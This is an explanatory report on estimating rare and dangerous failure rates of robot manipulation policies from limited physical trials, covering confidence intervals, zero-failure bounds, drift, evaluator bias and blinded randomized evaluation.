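# Estimating rare failure rates of robot policies from limited physical trials

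## Robot trials, success rates and the failures that matter

A robot policy is a learned program that turns sensor readings, mostly camera images and joint angles, into motor commands for an arm, a hand or a whole body. Some policies learn by imitating recordings of people steering the robot through a task, and others learn by trial and error in a simulator. Either way, nobody can work out how well the robot will fold a towel by inspecting the finished program. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Beyond Binary Success* that engineers cannot tell from first principles whether a new architecture or dataset helps, so they have to run the robot and measure.

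Robot policies are usually tested by running them a few dozen times on real hardware and counting successes. The count is decent evidence of whether the robot can do the job at all, but much weaker evidence about a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts. If that failure burns someone, it may matter more than all the others together. Rare failures are hard to measure in large part because each attempt is slow and expensive.

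### One trial, from reset to score

A trial is one run of a policy on a task, from a set start to a scored end (many papers say "rollout" or "episode"). The evaluator is the person who prepares the scene, watches the trial and scores it. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a well-organised benchmark built around 18 physical tasks for two-armed robots, including stacking bowls, hanging mugs and plugging in a charger.

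A RoboDojo trial starts with a reset, in which the evaluator restores the scene to a chosen initial condition, meaning the arrangement of objects, robot and surroundings at the start of the trial. A touchscreen lays a transparent picture of that arrangement over the live camera view, and the evaluator moves the objects until the two images match. The evaluator then starts the policy from the same screen, which also has an emergency stop, and cameras record the trial. Three people score each recording independently, without knowing which policy they are watching, and the trial's score is the average of the three. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes the usual procedure as simpler, with one operator arranging, resetting and scoring everything.

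Learned policies can be very sensitive to initial conditions. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, trained a home-built arm to move a cube into a tray. The policy succeeded at the first attempt when run on its own, but failed five times out of five inside an automatic loop. It failed because each attempt in the loop began wherever the arm had last stopped, while every training demonstration had begun from one fixed pose. Adding a five-second return to that pose between attempts fixed the problem.

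Scoring can also go wrong, because observers may disagree about whether a trial succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated over the table, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three called the trial a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends writing detailed criteria before the first trial and having someone who did not write the criteria apply them.

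"Success rate" can mean two things. The observed success rate is the share of trials scored as successes, such as 7 out of 10. The true success rate is the probability that a trial succeeds under the tested conditions. The true rate can't be observed directly, so the observed rate is used to estimate it, and the estimate is rough with only 10 trials.

### What a trial costs

The main burden of physical trials is usually staff time. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) note that the evaluator normally has to be present throughout, and that a single trial may take a few minutes. Their example is the comparison of OpenVLA, a general-purpose manipulation policy, with its rivals. It took more than 2,500 trials on four robot setups at three institutions and more than 100 hours of human labour, or roughly two and a half minutes per trial. *R2S-Eval* (2026) reports that total operator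 time for running, resetting, monitoring and recording grew roughly in proportion to the number of trials, so running more of them does not much reduce the time each one takes.

Telrandhe and Sharma recorded the duration of every attempt their robot arm made, the total distance its joints turned (a stand-in for wear on the motors) and any call for human help. In their first ten-minute session, successes took 18 to 40 seconds, while failures tended to run until a cut-off at about 48 seconds. Five of the 11 attempts failed, and those five took up 56% of the time the policies spent running. A bad policy can therefore take longer to test than a good one, at least when it fails by hovering over a cube until the cut-off.

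Some failures waste much more than 48 seconds. Motors can shut down after a collision, and objects can fall out of reach. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that a failed attempt may break the object or leave the robot unable to continue. Measuring dangerous failures by waiting for them to happen is therefore a problem, because each one observed happens in the laboratory and may do damage there.

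Automation can reduce the human labor that physical trials require. Zhou and colleagues replaced the human evaluator with two learned components, one that resets the scene and one that judges success from camera images. Their system ran about 500 trials in 24 hours and needed a person three times. Setting it up for a new task took one to three hours of human effort, which is little compared with the hours it saves. But the tasks were single-step ones, such as opening a drawer, and *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) attributes the feasibility of the approach to that. In the other physical benchmarks it reviews, a person is still involved.

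### Why so many studies stop at 10 to 60 trials

Evaluations of manipulation policies often have only 10 to 60 trials, according to Snyder and colleagues. At two and a half minutes each, 60 trials take an afternoon. But researchers usually want a separate estimate for each policy on each task, perhaps under several kinds of lighting or clutter, and each combination needs its own trials.

In RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues tested 10 policies, giving each one 10 trials on each of 18 tasks, for a total of 1,800 trials. Their setup can run the 180 trials for one policy in 202 minutes. At that pace, giving each policy 100 trials per task would require 18,000 trials and take about 337 hours. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) attributes small samples both to human effort and to policies that produce their commands slowly.

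The most careful survey of how many trials researchers run covers robot hands. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered hands, of which 89 reported experiments on a real robot. Nineteen of the 89 never gave the number of trials. Among papers that gave a count per task or condition, the most common was 10 and the median was 15. Abuelsamen also calculated that a more demanding protocol, comparing two policies on three tasks with both familiar and unfamiliar objects, would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, excluding repairs and scoring. Several teams have done more testing than that to evaluate general-purpose policies, but it would be a lot for a typical paper about one robot hand.

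A tight budget also limits the variety of conditions tested. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that slow hardware testing leads researchers to use narrow test suites, which can miss critical failure modes. For example, if a policy drops an object only when its handle points away from the robot, repeating trials with the handle pointing towards the robot will never reveal the problem.

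### Some words from statistics

Most methods for interpreting these counts assume that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, as with two coin tosses. Robot trials may not be independent, because motors warm up, daylight shifts and parts wear, so failures can cluster. Telrandhe and Sharma looked for clustering in their logs and saw no sign of it. Attempts to place the cube immediately after a failed placement succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 28 out of 47 (60%) for all placement attempts. This check requires only a trial log, but 13 attempts are too few to rule out a modest effect.

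A confidence interval puts a range around an observed rate to allow for luck. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives an interval of about 30 percentage points either way for 10 trials and about 10 points either way for 100 trials, when the observed rate is near one half. Five successes in 10 trials are therefore compatible with a true success rate of 20% or 80%. The interval allows only for luck under the test conditions, not for differences between the laboratory and, for example, a kitchen where the robot might be used.

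Suppose an engineer changes a policy and the new version succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, where the old one succeeded in 6. The difference might be a real improvement or chance. A statistical test is a rule for deciding which. Its false positive rate is the chance that it declares a difference when none exists. Its power is the chance that it detects a difference of a stated size when there is one. Researchers usually cap the false positive rate in advance, often at 5%, and the power then depends on how many trials they run. With 10 trials per policy, power is very low unless the difference is huge.

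A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use during which they occurred. Exposure can be measured in trials, hours or miles. A robot that drops two plates in 50 trials is much less reliable than one that drops two in a year of daily work. Converting between units requires knowing how the robot is used. If each task takes two minutes, for example, one failure in 1,000 trials is one failure in about 33 hours of continuous work.

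### Finishing the job and doing no harm

A success rate measures only how often a robot completes its task. One robot can succeed more often than another and also do something dangerous more often.

Suppose two policies move pans from a stove to a table. The first fails in 20% of trials, always by stopping short and leaving the pan on the stove. The second fails in only 1% of trials, but always by dropping a hot pan. The second has the higher success rate, 99% to 80%, but most households would prefer the first. Used once a day for a year, the first would leave someone to fetch the pan about 73 times, while the second would drop a hot pan three or four times. A laboratory that ran the second policy for 50 trials would have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures.

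Leaving the pan on the stove is only a task failure, like a missed grasp or a run that hits its time limit. A catastrophic failure injures someone or does serious damage. Most catastrophic failures will also be task failures, but a robot could put the pan on the table as intended and scald a bystander on the way. Conversely, a policy that never moves the arm has a success rate of zero but will never drop anything.

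Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two robot arms pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate, and the evaluator recorded collisions separately from success. One policy served the pancake in 11 of 17 trials and collided with something in 2 of them. Another succeeded in 4 of 23 trials and a third in 15 of 18, both without collisions. The collisions would not have shown up in the success rates alone. However, a bump against a table is much less serious than an injury, and two collisions against none is far too little data to rank the policies on safety.

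Many published figures combine the two kinds of failure. In September 2026 the company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Under Figure's strict rules, a living room with one toy left on the floor counted as a failure, and so did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. These rules are reasonable for grading housework, but they count forgotten toys and safety interventions together among the 183 failures, and the 56% doesn't show how many there were of each. An intervention also ends the trial early, so we don't know what the robot would have done next.

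When robot policies failed most of the time, the rate of dangerous failures had little practical importance, because nobody would leave such a robot unattended. In 2026, performance is uneven. The best policy on RoboDojo's physical tasks succeeded in 23 of 180 trials, while human operators controlling the same kinds of arms succeeded every time. But robots already pick goods in commercial warehouses (Rivière and Denain, *Where Autonomy Works*, 2026), and the company Generalist has announced a policy with 99% reliability on tasks such as folding boxes (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026). Manufacturers also shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first three quarters of the year, according to a Counterpoint Research count cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, and theme parks, shops and other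 public venues drove most of the recent growth.

At 99% reliability, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each perform 50 tasks a day would fail about 500 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends almost entirely on the kinds of failures that occur.

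## What a given number of trials can show about one policy

A claim of 99% reliability refers to a policy's true success rate, but a test yields only a count of successes and failures. The statistical methods for estimating the rate from the count mostly date from the 1920s and 1930s. With these methods, a practical number of physical trials is enough to estimate a failure rate of one in five, but too few to estimate a rate of one in 50,000.

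### The binomial model

Suppose a policy succeeds with the same probability p in every trial, and no trial affects another. Take one particular record of 10 trials, say eight successes followed by two failures. Its probability is p multiplied by itself eight times, multiplied by (1 − p) twice. Every other ordering of eight successes and two failures has the same probability, and there are 45 such orderings. In general, the probability of exactly k successes in n trials is

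P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. This is the binomial distribution.

If a policy's true success rate is 80%, a test of 10 trials produces exactly eight successes only 30% of the time. It produces ten successes in about one test in nine, and six or fewer in about one test in eight. For a true rate p and n trials, the standard deviation of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 12.6 percentage points here. Because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many trials.

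The p in this formula is an average over initial conditions, which works well if the evaluator draws a new arrangement at random for each trial. Many laboratories instead reuse a few fixed arrangements. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies on five arrangements, five times each. Both policies always succeeded on three of the arrangements and mostly failed on a fourth. An evaluator learns much more from 25 such trials about those five arrangements than about a sixth. Correlated trials, such as a run of failures from one worn gripper, also make the real uncertainty larger than the formula implies.

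### Intervals for the success rate

The simplest confidence interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, treats the scatter as a normal (bell-shaped) curve. It takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard deviations:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval is tolerable near 50% and poor near 0% or 100%. Nine successes in 10 trials give a range of 71% to 109%. Ten in 10 give 100% to 100%, because the formula estimates the scatter from the observed rate, and a perfect score shows no scatter. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing software agents, rejects the Wald interval for this reason. A policy with a true rate of 98% gets 20 out of 20 about two times in three, and the interval excludes the true rate each time, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about a third of the time.

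A second problem is that the binomial distribution is lopsided near 0% or 100%, where the count has room to vary in only one direction, so a symmetric curve fits it badly. *VoLo* (2026), which tested manipulation systems in 42 physical trials each, cites the rule of thumb that n × p̂ × (1 − p̂) should be at least 5. It gives a policy with a 14.3% success rate as an example of a violation, but six successes in 42 trials works out at 5.1, which narrowly passes. Even so, the Wald interval for that policy is 3.7% to 24.9%, while the better method that *VoLo* adopted gives 6.7% to 27.8%.

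That method is the Wilson interval. It goes through every candidate value of p and asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of it, using the scatter that the candidate itself would produce. The interval consists of the candidates that pass. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

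If a policy succeeds in 10 out of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate starts at 72.2%. At that true rate, the observed rate over 10 trials has a standard deviation of 14.2 percentage points, so a perfect score is 1.96 standard deviations above it, the limit for a 95% interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accordingly reports 72% to 100% for its perfect scores in 10 runs.

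The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of k or more successes is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which the probability of k or fewer successes is 2.5%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower limit solves p^20 = 0.025, which gives 83.2%.

The table shows 95% intervals from both methods, in percent.

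| Trials | Half succeed: Wilson | Half succeed: Clopper–Pearson | 90% succeed: Wilson | 90% succeed: Clopper–Pearson | All succeed: Wilson | All succeed: Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.7–76.3 | 18.7–81.3 | 59.6–98.2 | 55.5–99.7 | 72.2–100 | 69.2–100 |
| 20 | 29.9–70.1 | 27.2–72.8 | 69.9–97.2 | 68.3–98.8 | 83.9–100 | 83.2–100 |
| 50 | 36.6–63.4 | 35.5–64.5 | 78.6–95.7 | 78.2–96.7 | 92.9–100 | 92.9–100 |
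| 100 | 40.4–59.6 | 39.8–60.2 | 82.6–94.5 | 82.4–95.1 | 96.3–100 | 96.4–100 |

The 95% Wilson interval is usually narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval. Averaged over possible true rates, it contains the true rate close to 95% of the time, but at particular rates it can do so less often. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, but it is somewhat wider than necessary. Wilson is a sensible choice for reporting how well a policy does a task, while Clopper–Pearson is safer when somebody will rely on the limit as a guarantee. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson for that reason in a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies that a vendor supplies as sealed programs.

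Typical robot tests leave a wide range of plausible success rates. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 25 successes in 30 attempts at seating a gear, for an interval of 66.4% to 92.7%. *UniW(A)M* (2026) reports 15 successes in 20 attempts for one policy on one task, for an interval of 53.1% to 88.8%, and notes that one more success would have moved the observed rate by five points. It does not pool its three tasks into 60 trials, because nothing suggests that they share a success rate. A pooled average would have a narrower interval, but it would describe the mix of tasks and could hide poor performance on one of them.

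### When nothing has gone wrong

For dangerous failures the usual result is a count of zero, and only one question matters: how high could the failure rate still be? Write q for the probability of a dangerous failure in one trial. The probability of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − q)^n. If q were so large that a clean run had less than a 5% chance, the clean run would be good evidence against it. The upper bound is the q at which the chance is exactly 5%:

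(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With no failures in 10 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9%. The bound falls to 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, 5.8% after 50, and 3.0% after 100. Fifty trials is a respectable number for a robotics paper, but a policy that passes all of them could still fail about one task in 17. (The table above implies 7.1% for the same result because a two-sided interval allots half of its 5% error to the lower end.) A one-sided Wilson bound would be 5.1%, which is too low. A policy that fails 5.5% of the time completes 50 trials without a failure in 5.9% of tests, so the Wilson bound would miss its true failure rate more often than the 5% a 95% bound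 allows. The exact formula is therefore better for zero-failure claims, and it is no harder to compute.

The bound applies to whichever kind of failure the evaluator counts. If a robot missed its grasp in 10 of 50 trials but hurt nobody in any of them, the same 5.8% bound applies to its injury rate, but only if those 10 trials ran long enough that an injury could have happened.

One failure does not make a demonstration impossible, but it lengthens the test. GS and colleagues calculated how many trials it takes to show, at 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%:

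| Failures observed | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

All the rows meet the same standard of proof, but a longer test gives a good policy a better chance of passing. A policy that fails 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of completing 45 trials without a failure, but about a 95% chance of having no more than 10 failures in 306.

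Each row of the table assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Trying for 45 trials without a failure, then continuing to 77 if one fails, breaks that assumption. GS and colleagues come close to recommending this when they suggest adding trials only while certification still looks feasible. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time should pass only 10% of the time. With one extension, to 77 trials, its chance of passing rises to 14.5%, and with a further extension to 105 it reaches nearly 18%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) lists running trials until enough succeed among the practices that invalidate such bounds. It recommends writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing initial conditions before the first trial. There are valid ways to stop early, but they need different formulas.

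### Starting from a uniform prior

People often want the probability that this policy's failure rate is below some level, which is more direct than a confidence interval. Bayesian statistics provides this probability but requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true rate before the test.

The most common choice is the uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After k successes in n trials, the probability density of a success rate p is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). This is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Kress-Gazit and colleagues used this model for their pancake robots. For the policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials, the mean is 80%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 60% and 94%.

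The uniform prior barely changes the upper bound when no trial has failed. After 50 trials without a failure, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/51), or 5.7%, compared with 5.8% from the earlier formula. The probability of a failure on the next trial is 1/52, or 1.9%.

That last number should not be taken too seriously, because it depends on the uniform prior. Before any trials, this prior gives a 50% chance that the robot will fail in its first one, and only a 1% chance that its failure rate is below 1%. Those assumptions may be reasonable for missed grasps, but they are bizarre for injuries, since nobody would switch on a robot that they expected to hurt someone in half its tasks. A prior based on engineering knowledge could support much lower estimates, but whoever uses it has to justify it.

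### A home robot that should hurt nobody for ten years

A home robot that does 20 tasks a day attempts 73,000 tasks in ten years. If it should cause at most one dangerous failure in that time, the target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 73,000.

Fifty clean trials are far too few, because they leave open a failure rate as high as 5.8%, which would mean more than one dangerous failure a day. By the rule of three, showing that the policy meets the target at 95% confidence takes 3 × 73,000, or about 219,000 clean trials. At five minutes each, that is 18,250 hours, or about two years of continuous testing. A hundred robots working in parallel could finish in about eight days, but if people reset and watch every trial, the testing would still take about nine person-years of labour. If the policy changes in a way that might affect its behaviour, the count may have to start again.

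These figures assume that no dangerous failure occurs during the trials. A test designed to allow one would need about 346,000 trials. A robot that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of getting through 219,000 trials without a failure. A robot three times as safe as required passes 37% of the time, and even one ten times as safe passes only about 74% of the time.

The target is also less strict than it sounds. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would do 200,000 tasks a day. If the fleet just met the target of 1 failure in 73,000 tasks, it would cause nearly three dangerous failures a day, or about 1,000 a year. Each household might accept one incident in ten years, but the manufacturer and its regulator would see injuries regularly.

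### Conditions missing from the test

Running more trials does not reduce the error from situations that the tests leave out, and that error can be large. Suppose a child's hand is on the worktop in one task out of 2,000, and the robot presses down on the hand in half of those tasks. These accidents then occur in one task out of 4,000. At 20 tasks a day, that is one every 200 days, or about 18 in ten years.

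No laboratory would put a child's hand there for an ordinary trial, so this condition has a frequency of zero in the test distribution and adds no failures to the count, whether the laboratory runs 50 trials or 219,000. Even with no mistake in the arithmetic, the robot could pass the whole two-year test and earn a certificate for 1 failure in 73,000 while its real failure rate at home was 18 times higher.

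If the condition appears in trials only as often as it does in use, finding the failure is likely to take many trials. In 50 trials, the chance of meeting the condition even once is about 2.5%, and the chance of seeing the failure is about half that. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 4,000 takes some 12,000 trials without a failure. If somebody thinks of the condition in advance, ten trials with a dummy hand on the worktop would almost certainly expose the problem. Multiplying the failure rate in that condition by how often the condition arises in use then gives the overall failure rate. However, it is hard to think of the condition in advance and to know whether it arises once in 2,000 tasks or once in 200.

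Failures of this kind can come from changes that people barely notice. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy on four arrangements, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After a reorganisation of the laboratory, it failed all 8 trials on the same arrangements. If the true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 4,400. The Wilson interval for the first result, 43% to 82%, applied only to the laboratory as it was before the reorganisation. Gao and colleagues report that changing the camera view in simulation cut one policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%.

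Vincent and colleagues test policies directly in new environments. They took a policy trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table, and ran it 50 times in each of two altered scenes. It succeeded in 38 trials when there were other objects on the table, none of them red, and in 4 when a second red object was in view. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%, respectively. A user who needs a success rate of at least 60% could therefore accept the policy only for the first scene.

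Their method assumes nothing about how a new environment differs from the training environment, or about how the policy works internally, but its bound holds only for the environment where the trials took place. The 64.1% applies to a table with those objects on it, not to a third scene. The method also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same throughout, so even a sunset during testing could violate its assumptions. Intuition is not a reliable substitute for testing. In the paper's simulated tasks, changing the colours of a can and the floor badly hurt one policy, while recolouring a cube made little difference to another.

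The lower bounds come from a refinement of Clopper–Pearson that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the success count before computing the limit. This makes the bound as tight as possible on average, which is useful for comparing a middling success rate with a requirement, but the method seems poorly suited to rare failures. With 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower bound could be 86% or 89%, depending on the random number, and one time in 20 it would be 100%. The guarantee still holds over many experiments, but few safety engineers would want to defend a certificate that depended on a random number.

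### What a pass or fail leaves out

A success rate can hide dangerous behaviour, as with the two pan-moving policies described earlier. It can also hide mistakes in runs that reach their goal. *RoboLab* shows a simulated run in which the robot dropped a milk jug short of a bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake. The run still counted as a success because the final scene met the task's requirements.

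GS and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem in a simulated driving task. One policy never failed the task in 10,000 runs, so its task failure rate was almost certainly below 0.1%. But in 1,952 of those runs it exceeded its safety budget, a limit on the total penalty for unsafe behaviour. To address this, they count a run as a failure if the policy either fails the task or exceeds the safety budget. That would stop the dangerous policy from passing, but the combined rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure. Another policy had a combined failure rate of 4.6%, made up of 3.0% of runs in which it exceeded the safety budget and 1.6% in which it failed the task.

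Counting failures separately at each level of severity avoids mixing the levels, but the counts for the worst levels will nearly always be zero. The alternative is to score each trial on a scale, such as the greatest force the robot exerted on anything it touched. Vincent and colleagues show how to bound the whole distribution of these scores. They take the observed share of trials at or below each score and add a margin that depends only on the number of trials. With 95% confidence, the true share is below the resulting bound at every score simultaneously. In simulation, they computed 100 such bounds for each of five tasks, using 40 runs for each bound. For each task, between 91 and 97 of the 100 bounds held.

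This method protects against a policy with a good average and a long tail of terrible runs, but its margin is wide for 50 trials, about 17 percentage points. If none of the 50 trials exceeded 60 newtons, the method could show only that at most 17% of future runs would. An engineer who had chosen 60 newtons as the danger threshold before testing could use the zero-failure formula instead and get a bound of 5.8%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 15,000 trials, while 299 trials without a failure are enough to show that fewer than 1% of runs exceed a single threshold chosen in advance.

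## Experiments that repeat the same test and get different results

The binomial model assumes that a policy's success rate is fixed, so running more trials gives a more precise estimate. Several teams have retested the same policy on the same task and found that its success rate changed by more than chance could explain. The causes are usually mundane, such as a worn gripper or a different person putting a box back on the table between trials.

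### Five months of moving foam dice

*The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes an early demonstration at Google. Two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months, using the same software and learned model throughout.

Bose and Kuang grouped the trials by date, used the last two weeks as a baseline, and computed a 95% confidence interval for each group's change in success rate from that baseline. If the rate had been stable, nearly all the intervals should have contained zero, but only one did. Someone who mistook the groups for different policies would have ranked weeks 13 and 14 best and weeks 9 and 10 worst.

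Bose and Kuang then shuffled the same trials into the same number of groups at random, and the intervals contained zero. Shuffling didn't change the result of any trial, but it gave each group a similar mix of good and bad weeks, so the averages came out nearly equal. A few other tasks gave similar results. Bose and Kuang mention bumps, wear, lighting and battery charge as possible causes of the shifts, but they don't trace the shifts to any of these.

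The shifts may have been small, because with roughly 3,300 trials in each group, a difference of 2.4 percentage points is statistically significant when the success rate is near 50%, and 1.4 points is enough near 90%. A 50-trial test is very unlikely to detect a change of that size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that drift happens even on a very simple setup, but weaker evidence that drift makes small tests unreliable.

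Running more trials each week would not have helped, because the interval would only have narrowed around that week's success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time on average, but its weekly rate varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. An estimate of the long-run average from 50 trials in one week has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. With 10,000 trials in that week, the standard deviation is still 5.0 points, although the usual formula would give an interval of less than one point either way. Fifty trials spread evenly over ten weeks give a standard deviation of 5.8 points, almost as good as 10,000 trials in one week.

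Bose and Kuang recommend running the old policy alongside the new one and assigning each trial to one of them at random. Changes in the laboratory then affect both policies about equally, so the difference between them remains meaningful. They consider the absolute success rate less informative because it depends on conditions at the time, to an unknown degree. However, safety decisions usually require an absolute rate. A buyer needs to know how often a robot drops hot pans, even if it drops fewer than last month's version.

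### Three kinds of evaluator

RoboChallenge is an online service that lets outside teams run their policies on ten robots. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *RoboChallenge* that the measured success rate could change from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same policy, task and objects. To see how much the evaluator mattered, they had three kinds of people run trials on two tasks.

The experienced evaluators, who had collected the training demonstrations, tried to place objects as they had then. The uninstructed evaluators read the task description and relied on common sense. The result-seeking evaluators had developed the policies and wanted high scores.

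The result-seeking group got the best results. They watched which trials failed and moved the objects, seemingly at random, towards positions and angles where the policy tended to succeed. Yakefu and colleagues call this the "sweet-spot effect". The uninstructed group's results were less stable, because its evaluators didn't know how widely to vary the positions and could hit a favourable or unfavourable area by accident. The experienced group came closer to a fair test, but people find it hard to reproduce a spread of positions from memory.

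An evaluator can bias a test without breaking any written rule by running more trials in some positions than in others. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on the left half of a table and 30% on the right. An evaluator who spreads trials evenly across the table will measure a success rate of about 60%, but one who drifts to the left will measure a higher rate, up to 90%.

RoboChallenge addresses this problem with an image overlay like RoboDojo's, using the first frame of a demonstration that the team held back from training as the reference image. Yakefu and colleagues found the results more stable than the experienced group's, and the method doesn't require an evaluator who knows the task well.

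In RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues ran three policies through all 18 physical tasks three times. Each policy's overall success rate varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. For the best policy, independent trials at its measured success rates would give a standard deviation of about 2 points by chance. Three rounds are too few for a precise comparison, but the results show no sign of extra variation from evaluators or hardware.

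Results for single tasks were much less precise. On the task of storing an object in a safe, the best policy's success rate had a standard deviation of 23.1 points over three rounds of 10 trials. That is only possible if two rounds had the same number of successes and the third differed by four. Luck could easily produce one such swing among 54 combinations of policy and task, so no single task score is reliable on its own.

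However, a team could tune its policy to a fixed set of test layouts. Yakefu and colleagues say they have not seen this happen. RoboDojo's official evaluation guards against it by also running each policy on hidden, randomized layouts and rejecting submissions whose success rate there differs significantly from their rate on the fixed layouts.

Yakefu and colleagues don't try to control daily changes in light or slow camera drift, because they think a good policy should cope with them. The evidence on whether policies do cope is mixed. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports 80 trials of four policies on a small robot arm, in normal light and in less than a tenth of it. No policy gained or lost more than one success in ten, but with so few trials, the interval for one policy's change ran from a 28-point fall to a 45-point rise. In RoboDojo's simulator,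 changing the background, lighting, clutter and objects together cut one leading policy's score from 22.0 to 1.6 out of 100.

### Blind trials in random order

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, combines most of the available precautions. It tests whether a policy trained on hundreds of tasks, called a large behavior model, and then refined on the task of interest works better than one trained on that task alone. The team ran 1,800 physical trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple.

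The evaluator used an image overlay to set up an initial condition, then ran each policy once from that condition, in random order, with a reset between trials, before moving on to the next condition. The evaluator was not told which policy was running. Because the policies took turns, a change in the light or a loosening gripper would affect all of them about equally. Blinding also made it harder to give a favoured policy an easier reset or a more generous score, although an evaluator might still recognise a policy from the way it moves.

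*ArmnetBench v0.1* lists some problems that arise in practice. On one of its robot stations, the front camera was out of position for every policy except one. If that policy had done best, nobody could have told whether the policy or the camera position was the reason. If the policies had taken turns, the misaligned camera would have affected all of them. A medicine carton and some velcro also wore down during the evaluation, and operators had some freedom over when to stop a trial. The team discarded two trials because of incorrect resets.

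In *The Gaussian Is Enough*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026) later compared policies over 1,250 physical trials, likewise running all of them in random order at each initial condition. The evaluator may be tired by the end of the day, but the random order spreads any effect on scoring across all the policies.

The Toyota team also checked the human scoring in its 2025 study. Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then reviewed about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, a total that includes some from earlier rounds of testing. The discrepancy was 2.31% for success and 6.25% for all the questions. The team corrected five trials in which the recorded success contradicted the detailed answers.

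A 2% scoring error hardly matters when policies succeed about half the time, as the team intended when it designed the tasks, but it matters a great deal when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 1,000 trials and reviewers dispute 2.31% of the scores, there are about 23 disputed trials for every real failure. An injury is probably easier to recognise than a badly sliced apple, but anyone counting rare failures should still have a second person check every recorded failure and a good sample of the recorded successes.

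With all these precautions, the study could separate the policies when it pooled results across tasks. The refined large behavior model beat the single-task policies in every pooled comparison. On individual tasks the results were less clear:

| Physical trials | Comparisons in which the refined model had a significantly higher success rate |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, normal conditions | 2 of 3 |
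| Familiar tasks, altered objects or robot station | 2 of 5 |
| New, longer tasks | 2 of 5 |

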